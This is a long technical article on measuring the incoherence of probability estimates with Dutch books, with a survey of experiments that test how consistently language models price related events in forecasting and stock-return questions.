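The theorem classifies prices only as coherent or incoherent. A system that prices the two parties at 0.60 and 0.41 is incoherent, and so is one that prices them at 0.60 each, but the bettor makes 1 cent from the first and 20 cents from the second. The bettor's profit reflects this difference, but it also doubles if the bettor doubles every stake, so *Dutch Books for Language Models* limits the total stake to 1.

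Number the events i = 1, …, n and call their prices pᵢ. Number the possible outcomes j = 1, …, m, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bettor's stake on event i is bᵢ, negative if it sells. In outcome j the bettor's profit is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events, so the largest profit it can guarantee is

G = max over b, with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of minⱼ Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

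This is a *linear program*, meaning that both the quantity to maximise and the limits on it are linear, and standard software can solve it. To put it in the usual form, split each stake into an amount bought, uᵢ, and an amount sold, vᵢ, neither of which can be negative. The bettor then chooses these amounts and a number t so as to

maximise t

subject to Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σ(uᵢ + vᵢ) ≤ 1.

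At the solution, t is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome. When the price is 0.6 for each of the two parties, the best plan is to sell one ticket on each that pays 50 cents if that party wins. The bettor sells the two tickets for 30 cents each, pays out 50 cents whichever party wins, and keeps 10 cents, so G = 0.1.

G also measures how far the prices are from being coherent. The nearest coherent prices for the two parties are 0.5 and 0.5, so each price has to move by 0.1. In general, we can make the prices coherent without moving any of them by more than G, and no smaller limit would work.

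The bettor can't do better than this. Any coherent prices rᵢ agree with some probability distribution over the outcomes, and under that distribution the bettor's average profit is Σbᵢ(rᵢ − pᵢ). The guaranteed profit can't exceed this average, and since the stakes total at most 1, the average can't exceed the largest gap |rᵢ − pᵢ|. This is true for every coherent set of prices, including the nearest.

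A game between the bettor and an opponent shows that the bettor can do this well. The bettor chooses the stakes, and the opponent chooses a probability distribution over the outcomes to keep the bettor's average profit low. If the opponent had to choose first, the bettor would put its whole stake on the event with the largest gap, and its average profit would equal that gap. The opponent would therefore pick the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible. In the real test the bettor must choose first, but by the minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, it can guarantee the same average profit. The Dutch book theorem and its converse follow, because the guaranteed profit is zero exactly when no price needs correcting.

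*Dutch Books for Language Models* gives an example from its stock-market questions. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two narrow ranges add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability for the wide range. Using these probabilities as prices, the bettor buys a bet on each narrow range and sells one on the wide range, with a stake of one third on each. If the return is between −1 and 1, the bettor wins one of the narrow bets and pays out the same amount on the wide one. Otherwise, none of the bets pays. Either way, the bettor keeps a third of 0.0334, or 0.0111. Raising both narrow prices by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes the narrow prices add up to the wide one.

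### A logarithmic alternative

In the linear program, the system's prices stay fixed however much the bettor trades. Paleka and colleagues instead treat the system's probabilities as the opening prices of a *logarithmic market maker*, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it as people trade. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to r earns ln r − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the new prices that maximize its worst-case profit.

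Suppose the system prices an event at a and its negation at b, and the bettor moves these prices to r and 1 − r. Its profit is 2 ln r − ln(a(1 − b)) if the event happens and 2 ln(1 − r) − ln((1 − a)b) if it doesn't. As r rises, one of these goes up and the other goes down, so the worst case is best when they are equal. Solving for r and substituting it back gives a guaranteed profit of

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

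The two measures disagree about which of the following pairs is worse.

| Event | Negation | G, from the linear program | Nearest coherent prices for G | V, from the market maker | Bettor's new prices for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.010 | 0.449 and 0.551 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.057 | 0.966 and 0.034 |

G and V are in different units, so values can only be compared within a column. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10, and for an event and its negation, G depends only on the size of that gap. But a price of 0.89 for an event implies 0.11 for its negation, which is eleven times the price the system quoted. With 0.50 and 0.60, the implied and quoted prices of the negation differ only by a factor of 1.2. Paleka and colleagues find it counterintuitive, in many applications, to call these equally bad. Their objection is convincing where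 small probabilities matter, because a company selling flood insurance needs to know whether the risk is 1% or 11%. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, G may be the more sensible measure.

The measures also weight small contradictions differently. If the system prices an event at 0.50 and its negation at 0.51, V is about 0.0001, a hundredth of its value for 0.50 and 0.60, while G is a tenth of its value for that pair. V therefore gives less weight to the small differences that random sampling produces. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure only if V is at least 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving two rival parties a total of 110%. V also has no upper limit. A system that prices both an event and its negation at 0 has an infinite V but a G of 0.5, so a tester who uses V must decide how to handle answers of exactly 0 or 1.

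Paleka and colleagues also propose a statistical measure, which treats a contradiction as possible sampling error. They imagine a forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event happens. Such a forecaster's estimates vary less when the probability is close to 0 or 1, so the same gap is more suspicious there. For an event and its negation, the measure is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001),

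which is about 0.14 for the pair 0.50 and 0.60, and 0.30 for 0.89 and 0.01. The pass mark of 0.129 corresponds to 400 simulations and 99% confidence. But the researchers chose the number 400 to match their other pass mark. It isn't an estimate of how much any particular model's answers vary, so a failure doesn't show that the contradiction is too large to be that model's ordinary noise.

V can also be seen as a distance from coherence. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines a family of such measures. One chooses a formula for how far a corrected price r is from the original price p, adds the results for all the events, and finds the coherent prices that give the smallest total. If the formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)), the smallest total for an event and its negation is exactly V. With the squared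 difference instead, both pairs in the table score 0.005.

These distances also have a meaning outside betting. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues showing that, for any scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, moving from incoherent prices to the nearest coherent ones improves the total score whatever happens, provided distance is defined to suit the rule. With an event priced at 0.50 and its negation at 0.60, moving the prices to 0.45 and 0.55 reduces the total squared error from 0.61 to 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't. The improvement is 0.005 either way, which equals the squared distance between the old and new prices. Someone who refuses every bet therefore still has a reason to avoid incoherence. However, the guarantee covers only the total score. If the event happens, lowering its price from 0.50 to 0.45 makes that forecast worse,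 but the better forecast for the negation more than makes up for it.

### What to divide the loss by

Limiting the total stake to 1 is the same as dividing the bettor's profit by the total stake, but other divisors are possible. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane divided the guaranteed loss by the money that one side or the other would have to put in escrow, which is the most that side could lose on each bet. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), they also considered dividing by the stake itself, which they called the neutral choice. When there are several bets, the divisor can be the sum of their sizes or only the largest.

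This gives six possible scores for the two parties priced at 0.6. The system loses 20 cents on a pair of $1 tickets in every case.

| Size of a bet | Size of each ticket | Loss divided by total size | Loss divided by largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stake | $1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The most the system can lose | $0.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| The most the bettor can lose | $0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Dividing by the escrow gives a score that is easy to interpret but can be strange. Suppose a system prices an impossible event at 0.01. The bettor sells it a $1 ticket for a cent, and the system is sure to lose that cent. Since a cent is also the most it could lose, its score is 1. It would get the same score for pricing the event at 0.50, and a score of 0 for pricing it at exactly 0. Dividing by the $1 stake instead gives 0.01 for the first price and 0.50 for the second, which is much more sensible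 for a system that may only have made a rounding error.

Schervish and colleagues conclude that the neutral choice seems to have better mathematical properties, although they had found no practical interpretation for it. With a finite list of events, a small change in the prices changes the score only slightly. For bets on events, the stake is also the sum of the two sides' greatest possible losses, 60 cents and 40 cents in this example. Dividing by the total stake also gives the score the useful interpretation described above, as the largest correction that any price needs.

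Dividing by the largest stake instead lets the bettor stake a full unit on every event, and the score is then the smallest possible sum of all the corrections. The choice of divisor can change which of two systems looks worse. The stock-market prices above score 0.0111 when divided by the total stake and 0.0334 when divided by the largest. A system whose prices for an event and its negation add up to 1.03 scores 0.015 and 0.030 respectively. The stock-market prices score worse on the second measure because they need three corrections, which are individually smaller but add up to more.

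### Adding events to the list

Asking the system to price more events can raise its guaranteed profit score but never lower it, because the bettor can always put no stake on a new event and keep the profit it had before. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are the only candidates in an election, and a system prices "Ann or Bob" at 0.8 and "Bob or Carol" at 0.8. These prices are coherent, since Bob's chance could be 0.6 and the others' 0.2 each. If the system then prices "Ann or Carol" at 0.8 too, the bettor can sell it all three tickets for $2.40. Exactly two of them will pay $1 each, so the bettor keeps 40 cents on a total stake of $3, and the score rises from 0 to 0.133.

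However, new contradictions don't always raise the score. If a system prices both parties at 0.6 in one election, it scores 0.1. If it makes the same mistake about a second, unrelated election, it still scores 0.1, because splitting the stake between two equally profitable Dutch books earns the bettor no more than putting it all on one. If the second mistake were smaller, the bettor would ignore it. If the tester divided by the largest stake or used the logarithmic measure, a second equal mistake would double the score, so either is better for measuring the total amount of contradiction.

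A tester comparing two systems should ask them about the same events. Otherwise, the system asked about more events, or about events with more logical connections between them, gives the bettor more chances to find a contradiction. Checking every connection is rarely practical, because the number of possible outcomes can double with each added event.

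## What simulated bettors have found in language models

Researchers have run betting tests and similar consistency checks on dozens of language models. The average profit a bettor can guarantee against a model on a set of questions ranges from almost nothing to 20 cents per dollar staked, and on a few topics the typical profit is close to 50 cents. It depends on the model, which questions the tester combines, and whether the tester asks them together. All of these experiments treat a model's prices as simultaneous, even if it answered the questions one after another.

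### Early checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr wanted a way to test systems whose answers no human could grade. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 one-sentence forecasting questions, and both gave inconsistent answers, even on checks as simple as comparing an event with its negation. Each check had its own scoring formula, and Paleka and colleagues later pointed out that this made it unclear how to compare failures on different checks.

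In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from psychology. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. The models gave separate probabilities for each event, for both, for either, and for one without the other. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into sums that would equal zero for a coherent forecaster, including these two:

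Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

In people's answers, Z₁ is usually near zero and Z₃ is above zero, and the models' answers followed the same pattern. One explanation is that a forecaster moves every probability partway towards 0.5. Suppose she reports 0.8 times her real probability plus 0.1. Real probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B but not A" and 0.5 for "A or B" become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so Z₃ is 0.10. Z₁ adds two probabilities and subtracts two, so the extra tenths cancel. The probabilities of an event and its negation also still add up to 1 (0.7 and 0.3 become 0.66 and 0.34), so a tester who checked only negations would miss the distortion.

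The larger models in each family had smaller errors, but none was perfectly coherent.

### Ten logical checks

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, some both with and without written reasoning. They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They used GPT-4o to combine these into groups of logically related questions, and each model estimated a probability for every question in a group separately.

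Three of the ten checks use conditional bets, which are refunded if a stated condition fails. Suppose a system prices rain at 0.5, a train delay given rain at 0.6, and both rain and a delay at 0.4. The price for both should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The bettor sells the system a $1 ticket on both rain and a delay for 40 cents. It then buys a $1 ticket on a delay given rain for 60 cents, and a ticket that pays 60 cents if it rains for 30 cents. If it stays dry, the bettor gets the 60 cents back, loses the 30 cents and keeps the 40. If it rains, the rain ticket pays 60 cents and any payouts on the two delay tickets cancel. The bettor makes 10 cents in every case.

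The expected-evidence check compares an event's price with the weighted average of its conditional prices. The questions included whether the space industry's annual revenue would exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and whether the Democrats would win the House of Representatives in 2026. If a system gives the Democrats a 60% chance, and prices the revenue target at 0.10 if they win and 0.20 if they don't, its unconditional price for the revenue target should be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

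The table lists all ten checks. A model fails a check when a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 on the logarithmic measure. The failure rates are for the news questions. The correlations are between a model's average violation and its Brier score.

| Rule for the prices | GPT-4o-mini failures | o1-mini failures | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | Does answering 50% to everything pass? |
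|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and not-P add up to 1 | 43% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Two wordings of P have the same price | 27% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| If P implies Q, P costs no more than Q | 10% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| P + Q = "P or Q" + "P and Q" | 38% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 20% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 13% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
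| P equals its expected price after learning Q or not-Q | 27% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P" | 75% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| "P and Q" = P × "Q given P" | 88% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 85% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks without providing any information. GPT-4o-mini failed each of those seven less often than o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, but it failed each of the other three more often. GPT-4o-mini may have kept its probabilities closer to 50%, as in Zhu and Griffiths's explanation, which would help it on the first seven checks and hurt it on the other three. If so, passing the negation and paraphrase checks is only weak evidence that a model forecasts well.

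On the news questions, the three checks that a 50% forecaster fails also had the strongest correlations with accuracy. This pattern is less clear on the questions from forecasting sites. Each correlation comes from only about a dozen forecasters, several of which are the same model with and without written reasoning. With so few, a correlation below about 0.55 could easily be due to chance, and 12 of the 20 in the table are below that. The result for conditional probability is much more convincing because the correlation is strong on both sets of questions.

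### Fourteen questions about one stock

Paleka and colleagues' bettor used a few prices at a time. The bettor in *Dutch Books for Language Models* could combine all 14 of a model's prices for one stock on one day. The researchers drew 100 such stock-days from late 2025. The model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, but not the company's name. The researchers divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, not counting the certain event and the impossible one. The model priced each event in a separate context, as if different users had asked.

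The average guaranteed profit per unit of total stake ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model released by OpenAI in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This measure is also the largest correction any price needs, so moving each price by at most 0.2 percentage points would make a typical set of GPT-OSS's prices coherent, while a typical set of Mistral's would need corrections of up to 20 points. Mistral's prices were nearly as contradictory as answering 0.5 to all 14 questions, which would give a score of 0.25.

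The newest and most capable of the 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were not the most coherent. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so some of the differences may reflect how much each one reasoned before answering. Even GPT-OSS offered the bettor at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

The researchers used only GPT-OSS in the remaining experiments because it had looked unusually coherent in earlier trials. When they asked it about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, its average score rose to between 0.007 and 0.008.

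Linking events also raised the score. In one experiment, the model priced 14 events for each of two stocks, then the 16 combinations of their ranges, such as both stocks falling by more than one standard deviation. Including the combinations added 0.0024 to the guaranteed profit. Extra events can never lower the score, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison with eight events in every set. Some sets contained all four combinations needed to check one price, such as the price of stock A falling by more than one standard deviation. Others contained four combinations that didn't allow such a check. The first type scored higher by 0.001 for two stocks, and by 0.002 in a similar experiment with two days. The model's errors may be the same size in both types of set, with the linked sets giving the bettor more ways to exploit them, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the model handles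 linked questions worse.

### How the question is asked

Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS's incoherence. The model gave the same answer to 95% of the questions in all five runs, and averaging the five answers lowered the score only modestly.

Putting all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated them, and what remained was about as large as rounding could produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped, but pairing events with a looser logical connection made the score worse. The model can evidently make a list of prices add up when all the questions are in the same prompt. A tester who asks everything in one prompt therefore measures something quite different from what separate users would encounter, since each user sees only one price.

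Giving the model a count of how many past returns fell in each range made its prices more coherent, but telling it to do the counting itself made them much less coherent. It may have counted or adjusted slightly differently in each separate context. Naming the company raised the score a little, and adding a recent headline raised it a lot.

Some irrelevant remarks from the person asking also increased the score, by up to about tenfold. The researchers tried seven, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a mention that the person's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came when the person said they felt optimistic, and when they claimed no expertise but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

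A small shift in price can produce an effect of this size. Suppose a model prices an event and its negation at 0.50 each, and a mention of 70% moves each price a tenth of the way towards 0.70, to 0.52. The bettor can then guarantee a profit of 0.02, which is ten times GPT-OSS's usual score.

The gut-feeling remark is less clearly irrelevant than the others. In one context the person has a gut feeling that an event is 70% likely, and in another he has a gut feeling that its negation is 70% likely. A model that gave his opinion a little weight each time would be responding to different evidence, and it couldn't know that he had contradicted himself. The remark about the phone battery gives the model no such reason to change its estimate.

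### The same claim in two formats

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) compared prices both within and across question formats. Dragonevskiy tested four small models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. The models answered questions about real facts and invented things, and the prices came from the probabilities of the first word of the answer. The paper is a single-author preprint with no outside peer review.

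Within a single format, the bettor could make little guaranteed profit. The median was between 0 and 0.024 for all four models, below the 0.05 that Dragonevskiy had set in advance as the minimum for continuing the project. But these medians combine checks of several logical patterns, and a model that says yes to everything with near certainty passes most of them, because it agrees with both wordings of a claim, and with "A and B" as well as with A and B separately. Only the negation check detects this tendency. On that check alone, the median profit from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.105 in English, which means that its prices for a claim and its negation typically added up to 0.21 more or less than 1.

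The contradictions were larger when the bettor traded the same claim between a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one.

| Model | Median profit within a format | Average profit between formats | Average gap between the two prices | Claims with a gap above 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 | 30 points | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4 points | 4% |
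| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13 points | 13% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 14 points | 7.5% |

Dragonevskiy looked at this comparison only after seeing the main result and treats it as exploratory. The comparison also changes the language and the format together, so it can't show which of them matters. Reading prices from a single word also caused a problem. In one discarded run, a Cyrillic letter used as an answer option was also the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's answers. Bets between formats exposed the mistake, which shows that a Dutch book can reveal a fault in the experiment as well as in the model.

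Training on text prediction may explain this behavior. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and that 80% of those who assert it write formally, while 80% of those who deny it write informally. A model that predicts text perfectly would then give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. These probabilities correctly predict what people write, but they contradict each other as estimates of whether the claim is true, because the user's style is not evidence for or against the claim.

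Larger studies of prompt wording have reached similar conclusions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested common methods of estimating a language model's confidence and found that well-calibrated methods could still give unstable results when the prompt changed.

### Contradictions that a bettor cannot exploit

Modern forecasting agents search the web and read dozens of pages before giving a probability. According to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, frontier agents rarely fail crude checks such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to about 1. FutureSearch, which sells forecasts made by such agents, doesn't give failure rates. Its claim is compatible with the stock-market results, because most people would overlook a Dutch book produced by a gap of a few tenths of a point. The company also acknowledges in *The shared world model behind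 every forecast* that an agent answering one question at a time can give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%. It says it used to see agents change their answers a lot when asked again an hour later.

FutureSearch is more interested in forecasts that are coherent but absurd. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. No bettor can guarantee a profit by betting against these probabilities. But they imply an 88% chance that Austria is among Russia's targets if it invades any such country.

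The company had a language model look for problems like this in nine agents' forecasts on 1,430 questions and revise the probabilities. It measured inconsistency by the average size of the revisions. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, 0.96 percentage points per question, and was the most accurate. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

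This measure depends much more on accuracy than a guaranteed profit does. The reviewing model needs some information about Europe to recognise that 7% is too high for Austria. If it moves implausible forecasts towards plausible ones, its corrections partly measure accuracy, and the correlation is unsurprising. Constructing a Dutch book requires only the logical relations between the events, which is why it doesn't reveal the Austrian mistake.

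### Why coherent models tend to be more accurate

Coherence and accuracy are also related in tests without a reviewing model. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, guaranteed profit and Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. Paleka and colleagues' combined logarithmic score had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the Brier score on their two sets of questions, and their statistical measure had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

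Part of the relationship is arithmetic. If the guaranteed profit is G, every coherent set of prices includes at least one that differs from the system's by G or more. The theorem of Predd and colleagues, described earlier, then implies that moving to the nearest coherent prices would reduce the total squared error by at least G², whatever happened. For Mistral, G² is about 0.04, or 0.003 per question over 14 questions, which is noticeable because the Brier scores of all 15 models were within 0.019 of each other. For GPT-OSS, the guaranteed reduction is almost zero.

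General ability probably explains more, since a model that follows questions closely and makes fewer mistakes will tend to do better on both measures. Paleka and colleagues compared their forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Their combined logarithmic score correlated only slightly better with Brier scores than MMLU did, even though MMLU doesn't test forecasting.

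Contradictions may also be concentrated on topics where a model has the least information. Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but the median guaranteed profit from betting against it was 0.43 on questions about the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers, out of a possible 0.5. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports that models are more suggestible about the kinds of claim they more often get wrong. When a model has little information about a claim, the wording of the question can easily determine its answer, so two wordings can produce opposite answers.

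*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, shows that improving a model's calibration need not make its confidences more logically consistent. In the paper's set of tests, CoherenceBench, models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and common methods of improving calibration left these violations unchanged. This could happen because a correction can make confidences match observed frequencies without changing their order. If it lowers all of them along the same smooth curve, a harder question that had the higher confidence before the correction still has it afterwards.

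This is consistent with the correlations, which compare different models. A tester choosing between several untested systems has some reason to prefer the most coherent one, especially for questions that won't resolve for years. She has much less reason to expect that making one system more coherent will also make it more accurate.

### Confident nonsense

A forecaster can easily get a perfect coherence score by being certain of one complete account of what will happen. *Dutch Books for Language Models* gives the example of being sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The 14 stock-market questions show how badly such a forecaster could do. The Brier scores for the three imaginary forecasters below assume that daily returns follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation as before.

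| Forecaster | Guaranteed profit | Expected or observed Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 50% to everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always quotes the bell curve's probabilities | 0 | 0.205 |
| Is certain of a rise of less than one standard deviation | 0 | 0.38 |
| The 15 language models | 0.002 to 0.199 | 0.197 to 0.216 |

The certain forecaster prices the seven events that include her favourite range at 1 and the other seven at 0. She is usually wrong, and then she is completely wrong about eight of the 14 events. The bettor still can't guarantee a profit from her, because the return might fall in that range. She therefore scores better than all 15 models, although they are all far more accurate. The bell-curve forecaster does about as well as the models without looking at any of the stocks. Because these returns are so hard to predict, a low guaranteed profit on these questions shows that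 a model's prices are consistent with each other, but the prices may not reflect any information about the company.

Dragonevskiy found signs of such empty coherence in real models. The preprint measures how far each price is from 50%, on a scale from 0 for an even chance to 1 for complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored close to 1 almost everywhere, including on the checks where the guaranteed profit against it was near zero, so some of its apparent coherence came from extreme confidence. Not all small models behave this way. SmolLM3 was much more confident about real things than invented ones, as a sensible forecaster would be.

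A model can also avoid contradicting itself about a logical claim by endorsing neither the claim nor its negation, as Mohammad and Hasan point out in *Coherence Under Commitment*. A betting test catches this if the model prices both at 0.1, but not if it prices both at 0.5. A tester can make this harder by adding events that can't all be coherently priced at 0.5, such as the four separate ranges of a stock's return, whose prices would add up to 2. The certain forecaster's prices stay coherent however many events the tester adds, so catching her requires some events whose outcomes are known.

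## Whether incoherence can be removed from language models

Even the most coherent model in the stock-market tests priced related events inconsistently when they appeared in separate contexts. There are two arguments that larger models and more training data won't fix this, one based on how a language model selects words and the other on what its training rewards. Both arguments are about models that learn to continue text, but developers now also train models in other ways.

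### Choosing the likeliest word

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a next-word predictor must be open to Dutch books. His argument has four premises:

1. The model gives every possible next word a probability.
2. It outputs either the likeliest word or one drawn at random according to those probabilities.
3. Its word probabilities are *semantically coherent*, meaning that they follow from how likely the model treats the claims themselves as being. For example, "yes" after "Is A true?" must be as likely as "no" after "Is A not true?"
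4. It is unsure which word comes next, even when the question asks for a probability.

Goldstein defends the third premise by arguing that an ideally rational model would have to satisfy it. Without it, a model could learn that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space and still be unable to say who the first woman in space was. Some models have failed in this way, though GPT-4 did so less often than GPT-3.

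Suppose A and B cannot both happen. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked about A, 0.4 when asked about B and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". These probabilities are coherent, since 0.4 and 0.4 make 0.8. But if the model always outputs the most likely word, it answers no, no and yes, and those answers cannot all be true.

These answers could be reasonable. In a three-horse race, someone who gives each of two horses a 40% chance could sensibly guess that the first will lose, that the second will lose, and that one of the two will win. Goldstein acknowledges that some philosophers defend this kind of guessing, so he turns to questions that ask the model for a probability. In his next example, the model divides its word probabilities among three estimates, each coherent on its own.

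| | Weight | A | B | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second estimate | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third estimate | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The most likely answers for A and B come from the first estimate. The most likely answer for "A or B" is 30%, because the other two estimates agree on it and have a combined probability of 0.6. The bettor sells the system a $100 ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and buys one on "A or B" from it for $30. The bettor makes $40 whatever happens, or 0.133 per unit of total stake. Drawing answers at random is even worse, because the model may use a different estimate each time. A person undecided between the three estimates would average them, and the averages are coherent.

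The argument proves less than the paper's title suggests. Goldstein assumes that the most likely estimate has a probability below 0.5, and that there is a pair of claims for which the other estimates differ on each claim but agree on the combination. These conditions guarantee a Dutch book, but the proof doesn't establish how common such pairs are or how much the bettor would make. The model used for most of the stock-market experiments nearly always repeated its answer when asked again, so its contradictions probably weren't caused by variation in its answers.

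A developer can also use a few lines of code to average the model's answers, which the model doesn't do itself. The code could ask each question many times in separate contexts, or read the probability the model assigns to each percentage it could answer with, and then report the mean. In the example, the means are 21%, 25% and 46%, which removes the Dutch book.

Goldstein considers a related reply, that a model may have coherent probabilities inside it even if the ones it states are incoherent. Researchers have looked for these in the probabilities the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no", and in its internal activity. Goldstein accepts that these internal probabilities may be coherent, but objects that they don't guide the model's choices the way a person's beliefs guide her bets. For a betting test, this objection matters only if the tester wants to know how the model itself would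 bet. If the developer publishes the averages, those are the prices a bettor would face.

Another reply is that a model could calculate the average before stating it. Goldstein thinks training prevents this, because it penalises extreme word probabilities and because what people write about likelihoods varies as much as what they write about anything else. This argument is unconvincing, because an accurate predictor should be almost certain that the next number after "0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 =" is 21. The real difficulty is in the written reasoning before the calculation, which the model also draws at random and which may start from different estimates in different contexts.

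Rewarding a model for a low Brier score would also help make its answers consistent. Suppose A happens 21% of the time. Always answering 21% gives the lowest expected penalty. Always answering 30% adds 0.09², or 0.0081, and drawing at random among the three answers, which average 21%, adds their variance, 0.0069. This training therefore favours always giving the average. Goldstein says that later training on human feedback makes no difference to his argument, but training on a score changes which answer is rewarded. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025) in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made it more consistent, although consistency wasn't the target.

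### Coherent conversations

Goldstein's examples put each question in a separate context. He accepts that the argument doesn't apply if the questions come one after another in a single context. A capable model that has already written 30% for A and 40% for B can then give 70%, the only coherent answer, for "A or B". He distinguishes the *agent of the model*, whose probabilities would have to agree across every context, from the *agent of the context*, which lasts for one conversation and could be coherent within it. The stock-market results fit this distinction well, since putting all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated the contradictions.

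However, the first question can determine all the later prices. Suppose a conversation with Goldstein's model begins with "A or B". The model answers 30%, which rules out the first estimate, and then gives 10% to one of A and B and 20% to the other. If the conversation begins with A instead, the model gives 30% to A, 40% to B and 70% to "A or B". Each conversation is coherent, but a bettor with access to both can buy a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30 in one and sell the same ticket for $70 in the other.

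A company whose model answers thousands of users separately could give the model a shared record of its earlier prices, which would make its prices consistent across conversations. But the model would then have to keep whichever price it happened to give first, or revise the whole record.

### One claim in two styles

According to Dragonevskiy, the contradiction is in the probabilities themselves that the model assigns to words. In the previous section's example, the model gave a claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. This is one case of Dragonevskiy's theorem about a training corpus with two authors.

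The two authors contribute equally. The first always asserts the claim and the second always denies it, so each is consistent. Each writes in their own style with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and otherwise in the other's, where ρ runs from 0, if style reveals nothing about the author, to 1, if it always identifies the author. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first author is writing is (1 + ρ)/2 when the text is in the first author's style and (1 − ρ)/2 when it is in the second's. A perfect predictor of the text gives the claim those two prices.

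The bettor sells the system a ticket at its price in the first style and buys one at its price in the second. The payouts cancel whether or not the claim is true, so the bettor keeps the difference between the prices, ρ. When ρ = 0.6, the prices for $1 tickets are 80 cents and 20 cents, and the bettor makes 60 cents on the pair, or 30 cents per dollar of total stake.

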